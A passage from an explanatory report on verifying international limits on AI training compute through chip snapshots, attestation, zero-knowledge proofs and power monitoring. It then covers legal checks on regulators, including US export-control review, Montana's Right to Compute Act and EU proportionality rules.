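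The main gap is in step 5. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of this test, and Shavit left a secure and efficient version as an open problem. The firmware would also need to detect which chips are training AI models, since customers use the same chips for other work, such as climate modeling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt.

### Attestation from a protected part of the chip

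Recent AI chips have a "confidential computing" mode, which lets customers rent chips without the data center's owner being able to read their work. A developer could use the same mode to prove something about that work:

1. The AI chips and the server's main processor start in a protected state. They encrypt their memory and the links between them with keys that the data center's operator doesn't have.
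2. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The inspector confirms that the hash belongs to an approved program that counts training operations.
4. The chips release their encryption keys only after the attestation passes, and the work begins.
5. At the end, the program signs a statement that the run stayed under the limit, and releases nothing else.

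Intel and Nvidia already sell hardware that can encrypt the work and attest to which software is running, but the counting program is still missing. Even when an inspector can verify the system software, establishing what a developer's code did on top of it is an open problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND.

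*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown from confidential computing by running the same jobs with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 11% |
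| Answering users' questions, well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Answering users' questions, standard software | 30–40% |

Protection hardly slows the calculations themselves. Nearly all the slowdown in training comes from encrypting the data that chips send each other. A 13% slowdown would stretch a 30-day training run to 34 days.

These figures are for a single server, though. The protected mode blocks the direct route that AI chips normally use to exchange data between servers, so a 1,000-chip cluster could slow down much more. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, didn't measure this slowdown, and they assumed the protected mode is secure.

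### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Applied to training, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its starting weights and training data. Like a hash, this fixes them without revealing them.
2. Software turns every step of training into a very long list of equations.
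3. The developer computes a proof that it knows numbers which satisfy all the equations and match the commitment.
4. It combines the proofs of the separate steps into a single short one, which the inspector checks.

An inspector can check these proofs quickly, but producing them is slow. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. The system proves only a light form of fine-tuning, in which the developer adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Even so, each step took about 17 or 31 seconds to prove, depending on how many parameters were added. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take nearly two days.

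Full training changes all the weights, which is much harder to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that training takes a long time, is often random, builds on its own earlier results and requires vastly more computation than answering a question. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Training a leading language model takes a very large number of steps, each far bigger than one of VGG-11's.

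Liang and colleagues reached 13 billion parameters by proving something easier, how well a finished model scores on test text. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text, then proves the score. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model of that size. Such a proof could show that a model has or lacks some ability, but not how much computing went into training it.

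Proofs about finished models are improving quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. An inspector could use them to confirm that chips declared as serving an approved model were doing so.

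### Measuring power and traffic from outside

The other designs rely on the developer's chips or software. An inspector could instead attach a sensor to the building's power supply or to a chip's power cable, record short samples and have software classify each as training, inference (running a finished model) or something else. The inspector would then compare the results with what the developer declared.

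During training, a cluster's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in a whole facility's power meter readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a single chip's power cables and recorded it running 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings of the current supplied to an H200 to check whether the chip was doing its declared work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and memory use.

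| Source of the readings | Reported accuracy | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Finds at least 96% of training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute samples | Simulated data center |
| Probe on a chip's power cables | 97% correct | One Nvidia H200 |
| Chip's own sensors | 98.2% correct | Nine Nvidia models |

Accuracy can be lower when an operator disguises its work, but false alarms would add up even when it doesn't. The facility meter would raise about three false alarms a day. If inspectors put a separate detector on each of 1,000 chips, and each raised one false alarm a day, they would get 1,000 a day and would have to combine the readings before accusing anyone.

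The sensors are cheap compared with the chips, and reading a chip's own sensors doesn't slow the chip down. But the chip's owner controls the software that reports those readings, so an inspector could trust the readings only if the hardware protected them from tampering. External probes avoid this problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the probes would probably require inspectors to monitor the site continuously.

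Inspectors could also check network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving a data center. If an inspector later asks about a particular hour, the developer has to show that its declared work accounts for that hour's traffic. A more restrictive option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, as in RAND's fixed sets. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference.

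The four designs differ most in whom they require people to trust.

| Design | What the inspector sees | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Serial numbers, hashes, pass or fail | The chips' firmware and the trusted cluster |
| Attestation | Hash of the approved software, a signed result | The chip makers and whoever wrote the counting program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment and one proved statement | The mathematics and the proof software |
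| Outside measurement | Power or traffic records | The sensors and whoever analyzes the recordings |

### Inspecting a 1,000-chip cluster

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A company with 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in 29 days by running them at 40% of their top speed, so counting chips isn't enough to rule out a violation.

In April, the company trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 4.2 × 10^23 operations, or about 12 days on the whole cluster. For the other 18 days the chips run an older model that the inspector has already checked. The inspector uses Shavit's snapshots and a power meter.

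Most of the chips don't need checking. Shavit suggests that each chip take a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives any one chip a 95% chance of taking at least one in April. If the company secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the limit, the half above the limit would occupy the equivalent of 390 chips all month, even at top speed. A chip picked at random would therefore have about a 37% chance of holding a snapshot from that half, and checking five chips would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

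The inspection then goes like this:

1. Before training, the company sends the inspector a hash of its settings and training data, so that it can't change its account later.
2. During April, the chips take about 3,000 snapshots, and the meter records the building's power use.
3. On May 1, the inspector picks five serial numbers at random. The company removes the storage drives from the servers that hold those chips and sends the servers to a neutral site.
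4. The inspector checks the chips for tampering and reads about 15 hashes.
5. For each hash, the company provides the hash of the matching transcript and loads the transcript itself into the trusted cluster.
6. The cluster repeats parts of the new model's training. If the company saved 1,000 checkpoints, repeating ten of the stretches between them would take 1% of the original computing, or about two days on 64 H100s.
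7. The cluster confirms that the older model is the one already checked, counts the operations in the April run and reports that it was under the limit.
8. The inspector compares the power record with the company's declared dates.

By the end, the inspector has learned:

- the serial numbers of the company's 1,000 chips, which were already in a register;
- that the company still has the five selected chips, and that they show no sign of tampering;
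- the hashes and approximate times of about 15 snapshots;
- which of those snapshots came from the same piece of work;
- the hash of the company's settings and data, and when the company sent it;
- when the cluster was training, when it was serving users and how much power it used;
- how long the trusted cluster took, which hints at the size of the model;
- that the run the cluster checked stayed under 10^24 operations, and that the older model was the approved one.

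The inspector hasn't seen the data, the code or the weights, and doesn't know what the new model is for. The trusted cluster also kept the exact number of operations secret, but the inspector can estimate it from the power record, because 12 days of training on 1,000 H100s is roughly 4 × 10^23 operations at typical efficiency. To prevent this leak, the company could insist that the trusted cluster analyze the meter readings too and report only whether they matched the declaration.

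The inspector could also miss a run that only slightly exceeded the limit of 10^24 operations, because few snapshots would date from after it passed the limit. To be 90% sure of catching any run that reached 10^24, the inspector would have to treat 5 × 10^23 as the limit and check 12 chips a month. The company's lawful April run would be only slightly below that lower limit.

A failed check would be much less private than a successful one. If a snapshot didn't match its transcript because of a software bug, the company might have to reveal more of its work to show it had followed the rules. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

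The method could work on a large scale. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, among 10 million chips, would take 232,000 chip checks a year. That would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### What is ready and what needs years

Researchers who have surveyed these methods mostly agree that the ones relying on people will be ready sooner than the technical ones. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something. The other three use security features in chips, network taps and sensors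 that measure things like power. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these until research makes substantial progress.

Inspectors can also make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that many of the ideal methods weren't yet feasible but that physical access to data centers could often substitute for them. Physical access would be less private, since a person walking through a data center sees things that a proof wouldn't reveal.

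Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more optimistic timeline. It found that, even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could check some agreements with existing hardware. These estimates don't necessarily conflict with RAND's, because a "serious effort" includes major investment in equipment that few data centers have installed.

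Work sped up in 2026. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss all four kinds of design. In June, MIRI published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a proposal for equipment that governments could quickly add to existing data centers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps and re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, which is a useful test but far smaller than a cluster that trains a leading model.

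Some people in the industry want the tools. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI (quoted in Milton, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). Fortune (2026) explained that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it.

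None of the technical systems is ready for a treaty today. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that a pause on training now would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centers reopen. On this view, checks that keep the work private would reduce a treaty's harm, because people could keep using AI while the treaty was in force.

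### Strategy in the metadata

Even a private check can reveal when a training run took place and how long it lasted, which is as sensitive when an inspector holds it as when a cloud provider does. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a company passed, on fixed dates and after a delay. A treaty would still carry some of the risk, because countries would sign it partly to learn that their rivals weren't doing larger training runs.

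Detailed recordings are a more serious danger. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered a model's structure and weights from a chip's physical signals, or reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second could therefore collect information as sensitive as the code the inspection was supposed to protect.

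The inspector may not need so much detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. Kimpson and colleagues' facility meter needs only two readings a second. A treaty could cap the sampling rate at the lowest that works, and require the sensor to delete its recordings once it has classified them.

### The chip maker as a trusted party

Attestation requires an inspector to trust a signature that traces back to Nvidia or Intel. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust it, because both companies have to obey American law. An American inspector would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on chips. Shavit's snapshots have this weakness too, since the chip maker signs the firmware that takes them.

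Open designs would help. Google's OpenTitan project has published a design for the part of a chip that checks firmware and protects keys, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft have agreed to use a similar shared design called Caliptra. But an inspector also has to know that the factory followed the design. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its published design is another unsolved problem.

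The alternative is to trust the chips less. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system from MIRI in which the two sides would need to trust only simple analog parts that both could inspect. Repeated calculations and cross-checks would protect the rest until zero-knowledge proofs became practical enough to replace these checks. This answers much of the objection, but both sides would have to accept physical monitoring of the equipment. A country that doesn't trust Nvidia would rely more on inspectors in its rival's data centers, and would have to admit the rival's inspectors to its own.

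### Cheap checks and more of them

Intrusive inspections are expensive and annoy powerful companies, so officials have to choose their targets, which is one advantage for people who fear government power. Officials have fewer reasons to hold back when a check costs little and reveals little.

The methods are also flexible enough to be an efficient tool for censorship. Liang and colleagues' system lets the auditor decide how to score a model and which text to score it on. One of their examples is a safety check, but a government could use the same system to require every developer to prove, without revealing its model's weights, that the model refuses to discuss a banned political party.

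Repeated questions can also reveal what a single answer would keep private. The answer to "Was this run under 10^24 operations?" reveals very little, but ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about 1,000 possibilities. An inspector who could keep changing the limit would therefore soon know the size of the run quite precisely.

Supporters can reply that governments will check AI developers anyway, and that a narrow private check is better than handing over the files. That is a good reason to prefer private methods for a check that is already justified, but it doesn't justify every check the technology makes possible. The developer and the inspector could agree in advance on a fixed list of questions and limit the trusted cluster to those, provided both had to approve changes to its software. Baker and colleagues also recommend limiting verification to projects that use thousands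 of chips, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the same equipment.

### The choice of rule

Even a perfect check would show only that a developer followed the rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model stayed under a limit on operations doesn't show that the limit makes anyone safer. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which shows how easily a limit can miss the models it is meant to cover.

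The available technology may also influence which rule governments choose. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares checking that chips do only inference with checking that training stays below a limit. A training limit is harder to verify but would let some training continue. If engineers perfect only the easier check, governments may ban training altogether because they can verify a ban, even if a limit would do less harm. The easier check may also stop working over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as models do more of their work after the main training run.

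Better technology can't make governments want an agreement. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a proposed AI slowdown because he wanted America to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who proposed it conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

Private checks could still be useful without a treaty. Shavit suggested in 2023 that the United States and China might agree on permitted uses for restricted chips. Baker and colleagues similarly argue for checking how buyers use exported chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. A hospital in Shanghai could then buy chips to train a model that reads medical scans, and prove it had stayed under the agreed limit without showing anyone its patients' records.

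## Legal limits on regulators: scope, review and right-to-compute laws

A private check protects a developer only while inspectors keep to the questions they agreed to ask. Engineering alone can't hold them to those questions, but a law might if the developer can enforce it in court. US export control, the source of most American compute controls now in force, gives companies little legal protection of this kind. Montana took nearly the opposite approach in 2025 with a law that requires state and local officials to justify restrictions on computing.

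### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues ended their 2024 report with five guardrails for compute governance. These are principles, not draft legislation, but each suggests what a statute might contain.

1. Exclude small-scale computing and chips that aren't for AI. A statute could cover only data center AI chips, set a minimum quantity such as 1,000, and stop the regulator from lowering it without a new vote by legislators.
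2. Use methods that protect privacy. A statute could list the records an agency may collect and require the least revealing method that works. The ideal is a system that reports a single bit of information: whether the company complied.
3. Reserve controls for risks that justify acting in advance. A statute could name the harms that qualify and make the agency explain why later penalties wouldn't be enough.
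4. Review the controls at least once a year. The review would cover thresholds, lists of chips, ways of detecting violations and whether the controls work. The report's model is a US law on dangerous germs and toxins, under which officials must review their list every two years. A statute could also end any control that the agency failed to review.
5. Add substantive and procedural safeguards, in the statute itself if possible. Substantive safeguards limit what a regulator may do at all, such as which companies it may regulate and what it may ask them. Procedural ones include public comment, court review, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general, consumer advocates inside the agency, and public reports.

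Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that regulators also need flexibility because the technology changes quickly. A statutory minimum of 1,000 chips, for example, would exempt nearly every university, but if developers learned to train dangerous models on 500, the agency would have to wait for legislators to change the law.

### Export control without the usual procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most US agencies to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. People harmed by the final rule can then ask a court to strike it down, for example because the agency had no adequate reason for it.

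The 2018 export control law exempts BIS's export control functions from almost all of the usual requirements for rulemaking, formal hearings and court review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The main exception is that BIS must offer a hearing before it fines someone. A data center operator therefore can't use the ordinary route to argue in court that BIS had no good reason to set its remote-access threshold at 12 million TPP.

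Defenders of exempting export controls from public comment and judicial review argue that the controls are part of defense and foreign policy. They say that publishing a draft rule gives foreign buyers months to stock up, and that judges are poorly placed to weigh secret intelligence about a foreign army. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 itself exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public comment.

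These reasons justify speed and secrecy in some cases better than they justify a general exemption. An appendix to a National Academies study, written under an earlier export law, argued that courts could review more decisions without endangering national security if they decided legal questions but not political ones. Under that approach, a judge could decide whether the 25% charge on H200 sales was an unlawful license fee, but not whether China should have the chips.

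The earlier law, from 1979, had a similar exemption, but its section on *Administrative procedure and judicial review* also stated Congress's intent that new controls appear in draft first, "to the extent practicable", with a meaningful chance for the public to comment. The corresponding section of the 2018 law has no such clause. Exporters may not have lost much, since they could hardly have enforced a statement of intent that courts had no ordinary power to review.

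BIS often issues "interim final rules", which take effect before the agency has considered any comments. The AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule on remote access were both interim final rules. Comments can still improve the final version, but by then a cloud company may have turned customers away.

Congress gets earlier notice than the public. The president must tell two committees in advance about proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons. The committees can object, but Congress would have to pass a law to block a change.

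### Secret license files

The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets officials demand books, records and "any other information" from anyone subject to the export law. They must share relevant information with other enforcement agencies, and may share licensing data case by case with agencies that have no enforcement role.

The public normally can't see license files, so a small cloud company can't find out whether BIS approves larger companies' licenses faster. The U.S. Code's *Licensing* section gives applicants a right to know why BIS denied them a license, but they generally can't ask a court to review the reason.

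The law lets a committee's senior minority-party member request license data without the majority's consent, but only the full committee can decide to publish confidential material.

Since August 2025, BIS has also had to report to Congress on license applications for sales to buyers on US trade blacklists in arms-embargoed countries. The report lists each application's applicant, product, buyer, estimated value and decision. It would help Congress see who was selling to a blacklisted Chinese company, but not how long a Malaysian neocloud had waited for its chips.

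### What courts can still do

Exporters can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. In 2020 BIS blacklisted a Xinjiang subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, over alleged forced labor. Esquel argued that the 2018 law didn't allow blacklisting on human rights grounds. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that only an extreme error would justify intervening, and that Esquel was unlikely to prove one.

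Court cases also take time. Commerce lifted its June 2026 order to Anthropic after 18 days, and few lawsuits move that quickly.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana Governor Greg Gianforte signed the country's first right-to-compute law on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. The act's definition of "computational resources" covers nearly anything that processes information, from a pocket calculator to a data center.

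Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This closely resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply, which they use for laws that ban speech because of its content. A court might go through the following questions:

1. Did a state or local body restrict how someone owns or uses computing? Permits, conditions and administrative practices count, as well as laws.
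2. Was the use lawful?
3. Does the restriction infringe the rights to property and free expression? The wording is unclear here. Lawmakers may have meant that every restriction does so, or that the challenger has to prove it.
4. Is there a compelling interest, meaning one "of the highest order in protecting the public"? The Act gives four examples: risk policies for AI that controls infrastructure, action against fraud and deception, protection from harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centers.
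5. Could the government achieve the same aim in a less restrictive way? If so, the restriction fails.

The Act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to write a reasonable risk management policy. This applies if the system makes a "consequential decision" or plays a substantial part in one. The policy must consider a recognized framework, such as NIST's, and a plan the operator has already prepared for federal regulators is enough.

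This duty is weak. The operator doesn't have to write the policy until after it starts using the system, and the Act sets no deadline or specific penalty. Nobody has to send the policy to an official, and the Act doesn't define "consequential decision." Montana lawmakers removed a requirement in an earlier draft that operators be able to disable the AI. They also dropped the draft's phrase limiting compelling interests to "public health or safety," which gives officials somewhat more room to regulate.

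### The first lawsuit

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided a case under the Act, but one was pending. In October, Missoula's city council adopted an ordinance to stop data centers from expanding within the city. The ordinance broadened the definition of a data center to close what city staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*).

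CubCloud AI, a Missoula company, sued the city on November 4 over its ordinance restricting data centers. CubCloud argues that the city has no compelling interest in blocking the company's growth and that the ordinance isn't narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). Its lawyers come from the Goldwater Institute, a free-market group in Arizona. One of them, Dave Roland, said the city was targeting data centers because it considered them "the wrong type of business."

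If the court applies the full test, Missoula will probably struggle. The Act lists data center nuisances as a compelling interest, but the city could limit noise and light directly instead of stopping all expansion. The city's better argument may be that ordinary zoning doesn't infringe fundamental rights, since American courts have long let cities decide which businesses may operate where. If the court agreed, the Act would have little effect on zoning.

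The Act had already made other officials cautious. In August 2025, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Broadview, in Yellowstone County. More than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any such project. Mark Morse, the county commission's chair, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation*). A vague limit can discourage reasonable rules as well as abusive ones, especially in a county that can't easily afford a lawsuit.

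### The model bill and the other states

In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault credit Montana's law partly to Tanner Avery and his colleagues at the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state. Barkley and Chinault work for the Abundance Institute, which promotes similar laws elsewhere.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings mostly conservative state legislators together with businesses to write model bills, offers a model *Right to Compute Act* for other states. It is almost identical to Montana's but leaves out the duty for critical infrastructure. ALEC may have adapted its text from Montana's, because its definitions refer to "sections 1 through 7", which fits Montana's numbering better than ALEC's own.

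No other state appears to have enacted such a law by early December 2026:

- In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on June 10, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill-tracking page. The full House had not passed it by August.
- New Hampshire's 2026 bill did not become law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent for "interim study". The state's House had already killed a proposal to put the right in the constitution.
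- South Carolina had a bill pending in spring 2026.
- Idaho's measure failed in committee, as Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported.

### Freedom from whom?

Supporters of right-to-compute laws want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing power. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so in their view an additional license mostly burdens honest people. Barkley and Chinault accept that California's SB 1047 targeted only the largest developers, but they argue that it would have made lower thresholds easier to adopt later. They also fear rules that would require people to seek approval to run a powerful AI system at home.

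The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* also argues that companies will invest more where the law clearly presumes computing to be legal. Montana's experience so far gives this argument only mixed support. The Act may reassure a company planning a data center, but neither CubCloud nor Yellowstone County can be sure what the local rules are until a court interprets it.

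In Gizmodo's coverage, critics argued that the laws could mainly benefit large corporations because they limit what states and towns can do about AI projects. In Ohio, testimony against the bill focused on data centers' water use, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States*. A town that objects to a data center's water use or noise would face much the same legal test as one trying to control AI development.

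Right-to-compute laws also do little to restrain the legislatures that pass them. Montana's legislature can amend or repeal its act by an ordinary vote, or avoid it by making a particular use of computers unlawful. The legislature declared that the state constitution protects computing, but judges decide what the constitution means. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission describes Ohio's original bill as a limit on state agencies and local governments. In practice, such laws mostly move power from cities and agencies to the state legislature. New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment could have bound legislators too.

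None of these laws can restrain the federal government. Montana's Act expressly does not affect federal law, so a company in Montana has no more protection from BIS than one in California. Chip tracking, export licenses and the remote-access rule would continue unchanged.

### Expiry dates and watchdogs

A government that wants to keep a power usually has the advantage, but an expiry date reverses this because the power lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. This worked in 2015, when the law behind the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was due to expire. Congress renewed the law but ended the bulk collection.

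The history of US export controls shows that government powers can outlast their expiry dates. The 1979 export law lapsed in August 2001, but President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and kept the controls in force under emergency powers. His successors renewed that emergency until Congress passed a new law in 2018, which has no expiry date. To be useful, an expiry clause for a chip register would also have to forbid officials from continuing the register under another law and require them to delete its records.

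Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. They can read secret files that no court or journalist would see, which makes them especially valuable for overseeing export control. But they generally recommend changes rather than order them, and presidents can remove inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

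Independent operators can keep sensitive data from officials. For example, CSET has proposed that a certified third party run chip location checks. But certification by BIS would give the operator a reason to please BIS, and the operator could still have to hand over its records if officials had a legal right to them.

An independent reviewer needs enough information to judge a government's request for data, as well as the authority to reject it, as a precedent from banking shows. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. A 2010 agreement between the US and the EU requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check that each American request is as narrow as possible, and lets independent overseers block improper searches. In 2011, Europol's data protection supervisors found that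 Europol had approved some requests that were too vague to check properly.

### Europe's proportionality test

European law more directly limits what officials may collect. Under the EU's data protection rules, organizations may collect personal data only for a stated purpose, must take no more than they need and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules protect people rather than companies, so they would cover a researcher's login history but not the number of chips her employer owns.

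The AI Act adds some protection for companies. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work under the Act, must keep trade secrets confidential and must delete the data once they no longer need it. When the European Commission formally requests information from the developer of a general-purpose model, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. The draft Chip Security Act sets no date for deleting data.

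Courts can enforce these principles even against legislators. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires limits on rights to be necessary and proportionate. In 2014 the EU's highest court used it to strike down a law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of nearly everyone's communications for six months to two years. The law had a serious purpose, fighting terrorism and crime, but it covered people with no link to either. A rule requiring cloud companies to keep identity records on every customer, as the 2024 US proposal would have done for foreigners, might face a similar challenge in Europe.

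These protections have a large gap. Member states remain responsible for their own national security, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A government could try to avoid the Act by describing its monitoring as a security operation, although European courts have sometimes rejected that label when private companies had to collect the data.

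### A demand for a customer list

A hypothetical abuse shows how these limits differ. Suppose US officials suspected that an opposition party's campaign was renting chips from a neocloud, so they wanted the company's customer list and claimed to be looking for export violations.

| Limit | Who could use it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights | The company or the campaign | Could block the demand |
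| Court enforcement of subpoenas | The company, by refusing to comply | Officials would need a judge's order |
| A ban on collecting customer names | The company, if courts could review the demand | Could block it, but export law has no such ban |
| An operator that keeps no customer names | Nobody would need to act | Officials would get nothing from the operator |
| Access for Congress | A committee's senior minority member | Could reveal the demand to Congress afterwards |
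| Inspector general | The inspector, perhaps after a complaint | Could investigate, unless the president removed them |
| Expiry date | Congress, by refusing to renew the power | Nothing until that date |
| Public comment and yearly review | The public and the agency | Nothing to stop this demand |
| Montana's Act | Nobody, because the demand is federal | Nothing |

The constitutional claim would be serious. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to reveal its members' names, because exposure would have discouraged people from joining. But the company would have to be willing to fight an agency that also decides whether the company can export chips. If it quietly complied, the campaign might never learn there was anything to challenge.

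Congress could fix part of this by requiring officials to notify customers after a fixed period and letting those customers sue. It could also let courts review export decisions under the ordinary standard, hearing secret evidence in closed session where necessary. BIS could still act first in an emergency, but it would then have to defend its reasons to a judge the president can't fire.
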